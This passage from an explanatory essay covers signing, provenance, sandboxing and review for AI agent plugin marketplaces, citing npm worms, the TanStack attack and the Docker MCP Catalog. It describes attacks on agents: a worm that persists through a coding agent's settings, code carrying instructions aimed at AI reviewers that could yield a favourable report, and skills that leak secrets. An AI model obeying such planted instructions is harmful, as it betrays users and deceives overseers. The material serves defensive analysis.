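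Docker announced that month that it would retire the system. The certificates for its own Official Images began to expire in August 2025, so downloads failed, but only for users who had checking turned on. Docker's *Trusted content* advises users to turn it off. Docker scheduled four-hour outages in July and August 2026 to reveal who still depended on the service, and set the full shutdown for 8 December 2026. Docker can't re-sign other publishers' images, so those publishers have to adopt a new tool themselves.

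### Checks when a cluster admits an image

The two main replacements are Cosign, which is Sigstore's tool for images, and Notation, which uses ordinary certificates. Both store signatures in the registry next to the image, so nobody has to run a separate server like Notary.

Companies can also enforce the check centrally. Many run their containers on a cluster, a group of machines under the control of a program called Kubernetes:

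1. Someone asks the cluster to run `deploy-server:1.5`.
2. Before accepting, the cluster passes the request to a policy program. Kyverno can check Cosign signatures, and Ratify, together with a program called Gatekeeper, can check Notation's.
3. The policy program fetches the signature and checks that it covers this image and comes from a signer the company trusts.
4. The cluster runs the image if the check succeeds and rejects the request otherwise.

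No individual developer has to remember a setting. But the check covers only what runs on the cluster, and most local MCP servers run on someone's laptop. To cover those, a company would need an equivalent check in the agent client.

### Four registries compared

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured how often publishers signed and how often the signatures were valid. They examined packages with at least five versions released between 2015 and 2023: about 206,000 on PyPI, 92,000 on Docker Hub, 128,000 on the AI model registry Hugging Face, and a random sample of 50,000 on Maven Central, the main registry for Java. What publishers signed varied, from package files to individual changes to a model. The last column multiplies the two before it:

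| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Of those, valid | Signed and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | compulsory since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | discouraged from 2018, dropped in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | none | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

Docker Hub had a perfect score because its tool didn't let publishers upload a bad signature. On Maven Central and PyPI, publishers managed their own keys, and more than 99% of the failures involved an expired, revoked, missing or unusable key. The researchers counted an expired key as a failure even if it had been valid at signing. This rule accounts for 15 of the 27 percentage points of failures on Maven Central, so the signatures there were probably better than they appear in the table.

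They also compared signing rates before and after particular events. Rates fell on PyPI after it removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and rose on Docker Hub after an update that showed more information about images. Publicity about attacks had no measurable effect. Docker Hub's publishers did not sign more even after a 2019 break-in there, which left more than 100,000 users having to secure their accounts.

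The before-and-after tests are weak evidence of cause. One showed a small but statistically significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's decision, even though that decision had nothing to do with Docker Hub. The contrast between Maven Central and PyPI is more convincing. Both used the same signing method, but over the whole period publishers signed 94.1% of files on Maven Central and 1.2% on PyPI.

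The hardest part of signing seems to be starting. Only 2.5% of Docker Hub's images were signed, but the figure was 88.3% for projects that had signed before. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the initial effort deters publishers, though the gap may also exist because careful publishers sign everything. None of the four registries combined mandatory signing with a dedicated tool. The researchers predict that doing so would make signatures both common and valid.

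### Trusted publishing on npm and PyPI

npm and PyPI have since made signing much easier. npm has supported provenance since 2023, and PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. Both use Sigstore, and a publisher who releases through GitHub's build service can have the attestation made automatically. Users of npm can check the results with a separate command, `npm audit signatures`.

Both registries also offer trusted publishing, which lets a registered GitHub workflow release a package without a stored password, as ClawHub's version does. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing permission that expires within minutes.

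npm initially identified the repository only by its name. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how the security company Bloom Security exploited this. If a publisher renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could create a new one under the old name and release new versions of the package. GitHub's token also contained a permanent number for each repository, but npm didn't check it. Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages and tested the attack on one of its own.

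In October 2026, GitHub announced a change that ties each new trusted publishing arrangement to the repository's permanent identity when the first release succeeds. GitHub didn't say whether older arrangements received the same protection. ClawHub's trusted publishing also relies on a registered repository, so it needs the same check.

Bloom argues that agents increase the damage from such flaws. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, usually without anyone reviewing them.

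### Worms on npm

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. On npm, it runs when someone installs an infected package, steals any publishing credentials on the computer, and uses them to release infected versions of that person's own packages. Snyk lists the waves up to May 2026, and Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, describes a later one:

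| Wave | Packages infected | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 500 | the first npm worm to spread by itself |
| November 2025 | 492 | could delete the user's home folder |
| May 2026 | 169 | valid provenance |
| August 2026 | over 400 | packages with over two billion installs a month |

A further wave in April 2026 added itself to Claude Code's settings file so that it could persist through the coding agent.

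npm now holds each new release for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated system scans it. In September 2026 the security company Aikido found four packages that had passed this scan carrying a worm file from May, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. One was named as an MCP tool, feishu-docx-mcp. The file's digest had been public for months, so a simple comparison would have caught it.

An infected release of Tensorlake's developer kit on 8 October shows that installation needs a sandbox too. Tensorlake is a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the malware ran outside that isolation, on the developer's own computer, as soon as the developer installed the kit. Researchers found it about 11 minutes after publication, so developers who waited a day before updating would have avoided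 it.

### Malware with valid provenance

The May 2026 worm began with TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports. SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance levels, describes the steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges.
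2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that TanStack's workflows shared.
3. The real release workflow later loaded those files.
4. The malicious code read the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The provenance correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. This established that the packages had come from TanStack's build process, but not that they contained only what TanStack's programmers had written. A user who required the correct repository and workflow would still have accepted all 84 versions.

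The security company StepSecurity said the packages carried SLSA Level 3 provenance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. SLSA replies that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 requires isolated builds and protected keys, which rules out both the poisoned cache and the token theft. SLSA has an interest in defending its scheme, but its requirements are explicit. The disagreement shows that even specialists can easily misread what a valid attestation proves about the build service.

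Two other precautions could have helped. The first was an alert for packages published during a failed release run. This would have exposed the attack within minutes, because packages appeared on npm during both release runs and both runs failed a test. The second was to rebuild the packages from the same source on a separate machine and compare the results, although this works only if the build gives identical output each time.

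In September 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of dforge-mcp, an MCP server, without needing a flaw in the build. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the attacker took over the account behind the package and changed its release workflow to publish any change to the main branch. Version 0.2.21 contained a hidden line that gave the attacker remote control once an agent started the server. It remained the latest version for about 36 minutes.

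| Case | What the attacker controlled | What the provenance named | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | files in the build's cache | the correct repository and workflow | isolated builds, or a separate rebuild |
| dforge-mcp | the maintainer's account | the attacker's own change | approval by a second person |
| Bloom's test | a new repository under an old name | the attacker's repository | comparing permanent identities |

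Provenance can still help after an attack. The public log led investigators of dforge-mcp straight to the attacker's change.

### Paying someone to check

Curated catalogues accept far fewer publishers and pay someone to check each one. Anyone can propose an image or an update to Docker Official Images on GitHub, and Docker funds a team that reviews and publishes everything in the collection.

Docker Hardened Images are versions of common software, such as Python and PostgreSQL, that Docker strips of unnecessary parts and rebuilds whenever a fix appears. The collection had over 1,000 images and related packages when Docker made it free in December 2025, and Docker says it now has thousands. Paid plans start at $5,000 per repository and guarantee fixes for critical flaws within seven days, while free users get fixes without a guaranteed deadline. An add-on to the most expensive plan continues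 security fixes for up to five years after the software's own developers stop issuing them.

Vendors can also reduce free access. According to TechTarget, Docker criticised its competitor Chainguard for reducing the number of free images it offered. Docker's own Hardened Images required a paid subscription until the December announcement.

The Docker MCP Catalog applies this approach to plugins. It lists more than 300 MCP servers and is still in beta. Docker (2025) describes how it keeps local servers up to date:

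1. Each entry names the exact commit that Docker builds from, and an automatic check rejects entries without one.
2. Every night a program looks for newer commits and proposes an update for each affected server.
3. Claude Code and Codex examine the changes and write a report.
4. A critical finding blocks the update. Docker's staff read the reports and make the final decision.

The code under review could contain instructions aimed at the reviewing agents, so Docker runs the agents in containers. They can read the code but not change it, and they have no passwords or direct internet access. Docker keeps only a report and a list of labels from their output. These limits protect Docker's secrets, but a manipulated agent could still write a favourable report. Human reviewers might notice, but Docker plans to approve most updates automatically once it has tuned the system. By December 2025 the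 reviews had found security mistakes but nothing malicious, and Docker gave no detection rate.

Docker's *MCP Toolkit FAQs* calls the catalogue's security a "best-effort approach" and says that its checks are not exhaustive. For servers from other companies, the listed checks are building the code, starting the server and confirming that it can list its tools. These checks show that the server works, but not that it is safe. The FAQs say that Docker builds most of the servers, but Docker's catalogue page says that it builds and signs all the local ones. Docker can't control updates to remote servers.

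Signature checking is again optional. Users have to start Docker's gateway with `--verify-signatures`, much as they once had to turn on Content Trust.

The catalogue's main limitation is its small size. ClawHub lists tens of thousands of skills, so a marketplace with 300 reviewed entries would leave out most of what people publish, including nearly all small projects by unknown authors.

### Containers with too much access

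Docker promotes the catalogue partly as an alternative to launching servers with `npx` or `uvx`, which download a package and run it with the user's full access. A container is a clear improvement, but it shares the host's kernel and often has more access than the program needs.

Many images run their program as root, the administrator account inside the container. Root has fewer powers there than on the host, but it gives an attacker more ways to exploit a kernel flaw or an insecure setting than an ordinary account does. Docker's Hardened Images use an ordinary account by default.

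Users can also undo the isolation. The deployment assistant's server needs only one project folder, but if the user gives its container the whole home folder to avoid an error message, the server can also read the SSH keys. Some tools need access to Docker's control channel to start other containers. On an ordinary Linux installation, a program with that access can start a container that can read and change every file on the computer.

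## Should marketplaces require all three?

Suppose a marketplace lists a plugin only if its publisher has signed it, the client runs it in a sandbox with declared permissions, and an independent tester has signed a report on its behaviour. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. Users can't judge a plugin's safety themselves.
2. Each mechanism stops attacks that the other two miss.
3. The rule costs less than the harm it prevents.
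4. Marketplaces and clients are able and willing to enforce it.

### What users can judge

There is strong evidence that most users can't judge a plugin. Few developers read the source before installing, and Chrome users gave malicious extensions almost perfect ratings. Companies still leave much of the decision to users. CertiK, a security company, describes in *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* how ClawHub warns about a suspicious skill but installs it if the user confirms. Anthropic's *Claude Code Plugins Directory* tells users to make sure they trust a plugin, because Anthropic can't verify that the plugin won't change.

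DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released an open-source agent client called Harness in August 2026. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* advises users to install only reviewed plugins from trusted sources, but doesn't name anyone who reviews them.

The rule has exceptions, since a company's security team can examine a plugin properly and people who write their own plugins need no protection from the publisher. About 60% of active Harness users have made or installed at least one plugin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). These exceptions are a reason to apply the rule to public listings and not to everything a client can run. OpenAI already holds plugins in its public directory to a higher standard than those a company installs in its own workspace.

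### How much the mechanisms overlap

Each mechanism stops some attacks that the others miss. A signing key kept apart from the publisher's account would have exposed the malicious Cyberhaven update, which had passed the store's review. A sandbox can stop a correctly signed weather skill from reading the agent's secrets. Neither signing nor sandboxing would catch the instruction to restore version 1.4, but a reviewer who knew about the flaw could.

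The combined protection depends on how much the mechanisms overlap. If each independently stopped half of all attacks, one in eight would get past all three, but if they all stopped the same half, the other half would still get through. Attackers can also look for methods that none of the three stops. The text-recognition tool that hid a salary sheet in an invoice request had a valid signature and contacted only a permitted host. A tester would have noticed the theft only by tracking the data inside the request.

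### Containment first

CertiK argues that sandboxing should come before any further investment in review. Review alone protects users only if reviewers judge every plugin correctly, whereas a sandbox limits the damage from plugins they misjudge, including those that use new attacks.

CertiK uploaded a deliberately vulnerable skill to ClawHub to show how review can fail. OpenClaw's check rated it suspicious, but VirusTotal's result, which could take hours or days, was still pending. The skill installed without a meaningful warning, and CertiK used it to open the calculator on the host computer, which proved that the skill could run any command there.

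Part of this failure would be easy to fix. QGIS, an open-source mapping program, releases new plugin versions on its site only after their scans have finished, according to QGIS's *Security Scanning*. But a finished scan can still be wrong. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports several ways to get past Cisco's scanner. CertiK sells a skill scanner, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the limits of scanning.

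CertiK wants clients to sandbox third-party skills by default and enforce separate permissions for each skill. It says people avoid optional sandboxes that are hard to use, require repeated confirmation or break common skills. In a separate report, CertiK lists disabled sandboxes among the setup mistakes it considers at least as dangerous as flaws in OpenClaw's code.

The argument for sandboxing by default is convincing. In the tests by Aun and colleagues, limits on file and host access more than halved the leaks. Separate permissions are practical for local MCP servers but much harder to enforce for skills. Sandboxing also does little to stop harmful instructions that use permitted access, so it can't replace review of a skill's text.

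### Identity and records first

Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, starts from what happens after an attack. In his example, a finance team installs a plugin to reconcile invoices, and a week later a supplier reports that someone has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can establish which plugin ran, what it could access, what it sent or whether disabling it worked. He proposes six duties for marketplaces:

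- verify each publisher's signature and track every version
- describe a plugin's access in plain language and grant only what it needs
- limit risky actions by default, especially rapid repeated ones
- give users a readable history of what each plugin did
- be able to disable a plugin quickly, so that it actually stops running
- remove abusive plugins within a stated time and notify affected users

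The case for these duties is that they help against every kind of attack, including those that scanners and sandboxes miss. They would also have helped the Paperclip victims, who had to find and delete their copies by hand. Bouzoukas argues that small marketplaces can afford them and that outside reviewers can check the records. However, the duties don't include testing a plugin's behaviour, and keeping records can't recover a stolen password.

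He also wants marketplaces to publish two figures. The first is the share of plugins with a verified publisher and clear access disclosures. A marketplace could score 100% and still be full of malware, because a criminal can verify an account and disclose a plugin's access accurately. The second is how long the marketplace typically takes to disable a plugin, and to remove it, after judging it malicious. Counting from the first credible report would be fairer, because a marketplace that spent three weeks reaching that judgement could still report a removal time of one hour.

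Records can also invade users' privacy. According to *DeepSeek Harness Keeps Uploading Your Sessions After You Turn Telemetry Off*, Harness by default sends DeepSeek the name and version of every active plugin, including private ones. A company could use such a list to notify people after an attack, but a client can also warn them by checking a downloaded revocation list, without reporting anything.

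### Small catalogues

Another position is that users should install plugins only from a small catalogue where someone has examined every release. A reviewer with 300 plugins can learn what each one does and notice a strange update, which is impossible with 50,000.

Anthropic's directory works partly like this. Anthropic scans every version, and by default one of its reviewers must publish each version that passes. Until then, users keep receiving the last published version. If a new version fails the security scan, all later versions wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. Anthropic's (2026) directory policy, published in April, forbids hidden instructions. It also forbids skills that tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere, a rule AIR's test skill would have broken.

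Careful review is hard to maintain as a catalogue grows. Obsidian, a note-taking program, has more than 4,000 community plugins and themes. Random Chaos' *Obsidian Launches Automated Plugin Reviews and Safety Scorecards* reports that Obsidian's small team fell behind on manual reviews, partly because AI coding agents had made plugins quick to write. An automated system then cleared more than 2,300 waiting submissions in days. This shows that automated checks are fast, but not how many malicious plugins they would catch.

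Small catalogues suit companies that need a known set of tools. They are a poor default, because users who can't find a plugin there may install it from a source with no checks.

### Whether the rule is worth its cost

For one plugin, the rule is worth its cost if

$$p \, r \, n \, h > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the plugin is malicious, $r$ the share of malicious plugins that the rule stops, $n$ the number of users, $h$ the average loss per user and $c$ the yearly cost.

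The marketplace in the false-alarm example has 50,000 skills, 1% of them malicious, and a test that catches 87% of malicious skills and flags 2% of harmless ones. If every skill has a new version each month, the test produces about 12,300 alarms a year. At half an hour per alarm and an assumed $100 an hour, investigating them costs about $12 per skill. If a malicious skill costs each user $100 on average, testing pays for itself once a skill has about 15 users.

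If a publisher spends two hours a year signing a skill and listing its permissions, and that time is valued at the same rate, the cost rises to about $212 and the skill needs about 244 users. The result depends just as much on the assumed loss, since a stolen crypto wallet could cost one user thousands of dollars. The calculation also leaves out the harm from delayed security fixes.

The cost premise therefore holds for popular plugins but is doubtful for a skill that a dozen people use. A marketplace could scan everything automatically and add the more expensive requirements as a plugin gains users. Early users would have less protection, and the marketplace would need installation counts that attackers can't easily inflate.

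Publishers may not have to pay for the reviewers. Anthropic promises that listing in its connector directory, which covers remote MCP servers, is free and always will be. It therefore has to fund the reviews from its other income, so their quality depends on how much it chooses to spend.

### Hobbyists and control

Open-source developers have strong objections to compulsory identity checks and fees. Someone who gives away a small plugin may leave the marketplace rather than pay or send identity documents to a large company. Publishing under a legal name can also be dangerous for some developers, such as the author of a privacy tool in a repressive country. And whoever verifies publishers can exclude competitors. Android developers have raised the same objections to Google's verification rule.

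A publisher can sign every release with the same key under a pseudonym, but a banned attacker can then return under a new name. To limit this risk, a marketplace could give new pseudonymous publishers fewer permissions until they have a record of safe releases.

Even if publishers can use pseudonyms, the marketplace still controls what they can publish. Anthropic's directory generally excludes software that transfers money, shows advertisements or mainly generates images, which goes well beyond blocking malware. A publisher can appeal a refused version once, and Anthropic decides the appeal. A publisher who releases a new version in the meantime, even an urgent fix, forfeits the appeal. An outside panel would be fairer, but someone would have to pay for it. Letting users add other marketplaces limits the harm from a wrong decision but gives attackers a way around the rule.

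Someone must also hold the root keys that determine whose signatures count. Kirschner describes publisher identity and signatures as matters for each client, so each client company could have its own root and a publisher might have to satisfy several. One shared root would be simpler, but its holder could block a plugin everywhere, and one expired certificate could disable plugins in every client. Five organisations could share control, with any change needing approval from three. No company could then act alone, but replacing a stolen key would take longer.

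### Liability

Anthropic's directory terms place most of the legal risk on publishers, who must cover any claims against Anthropic that arise from their software. Anthropic may test the software but has no duty to monitor it, and can remove a listing for any reason without liability to the publisher.

A volunteer with a free plugin could therefore face a claim far larger than they could pay, while the marketplace that approved it has less financial reason to review it carefully. Making marketplaces liable for every malicious plugin would give them more reason to review carefully, but they would probably respond by rejecting unknown publishers. If they were instead liable for failing to do specific things, such as disabling a plugin within a day of confirming that it is malicious, their obligations would be easier to meet and to check.

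### "Verified" badges

The word "verified" can refer to a publisher's identity or to a review of the plugin. The "Anthropic Verified" badge means that a plugin has passed a stricter human review, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026). HOL, an independent registry, marks some Harness plugins "Owner verified" while also rating their security "Needs review". A user who notices only "Owner verified" could easily think the plugin has passed a security review.

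The evidence that badges make users less careful is indirect. Some antivirus products stopped detecting known malware once it carried a copied signature, and at least one malicious ShadyPanda extension had Google's badges. These cases show that a mark of trust can end up on malware, but not how much it changes people's behaviour. OpenClaw's *Security audit* sensibly warns in its verdict on one plugin that "benign" doesn't guarantee the plugin is free of risk. A badge would be less misleading if it listed what had been checked and in which version.

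### What the main marketplaces require

At the end of 2026, none of the four marketplaces below is known to require all three mechanisms:

| Marketplace | Publisher's identity | Checks before release | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | a GitHub account, with signatures optional | automated scans | optional in OpenClaw |
| Anthropic's directory | a GitHub account that can change the plugin's repository | a scan of each version, then a reviewer by default | off by default in Claude Code |
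| OpenAI's directory | a verified personal or business identity | package checks and review | on by default for commands in Codex |
| DeepSeek's planned marketplace | not announced | not announced | available in Harness |

OpenAI's *Submit plugins* contains the strictest identity rule. None of the checks in the table amounts to a behavioural attestation.

DeepSeek's case shows how commercial incentives can work against strict rules, since a company that competes on the number of plugins has a reason to avoid rules that would reject many of them. Its agent platform, Harness, grew from about 271,000 daily users at the end of September to 1.54 million on 4 November, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*. Outside developers had made about 35,000 plugins. DeepSeek plans to promote plugin authors' work and reward them with tokens, which pay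 for use of its models. It also promised better plugin security, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek Harness*, but has given no review rules. The marketplace had no launch date on 9 November, according to Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026).

Harness can use Landlock and Seatbelt for sandboxing, but InfoCity's *Конструктор для ИИ-агентов* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that the sandboxes are themselves replaceable plugins. DeepSeek would have to prevent an ordinary plugin from replacing the sandbox meant to confine it. Other companies can also loosen the defaults. Starry Hope's *DeepSeek Harness Coding Agent on Omarchy* (2026) reports that Omarchy, a version of Linux, starts Harness with permission to run commands without asking.

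Bad publicity can push marketplaces to add checks. In February, the consultancy Team 400 (2026) reported that new skills on ClawHub went live immediately without any scan. By 8 March, ClawHub was using VirusTotal, an AI reviewer and its own pattern scanner. Marketplaces can evidently add automated checks quickly, but they have been much slower to adopt measures that break existing plugins or exclude publishers.

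### Laws and standards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of software they supply commercially in the EU, so it could cover a company that sells a plugin or an agent client. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027.

The act doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. According to its preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it. Many plugin marketplaces may therefore have few duties under the act. The act also doesn't specifically require a separate sandbox for each plugin or an independent report on its behaviour.

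The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requested comments on the security of AI agents, with a deadline of 9 March 2026. NIST's guidance and the security checklists from OWASP, a non-profit group, are generally voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another rule requires them.

Bouzoukas suggests that a government agency buying an AI agent could use the contract to require any marketplace involved to keep records of what each plugin did and to disable malicious plugins within a set time. This would need no new law, but it would directly bind only suppliers that want government business.
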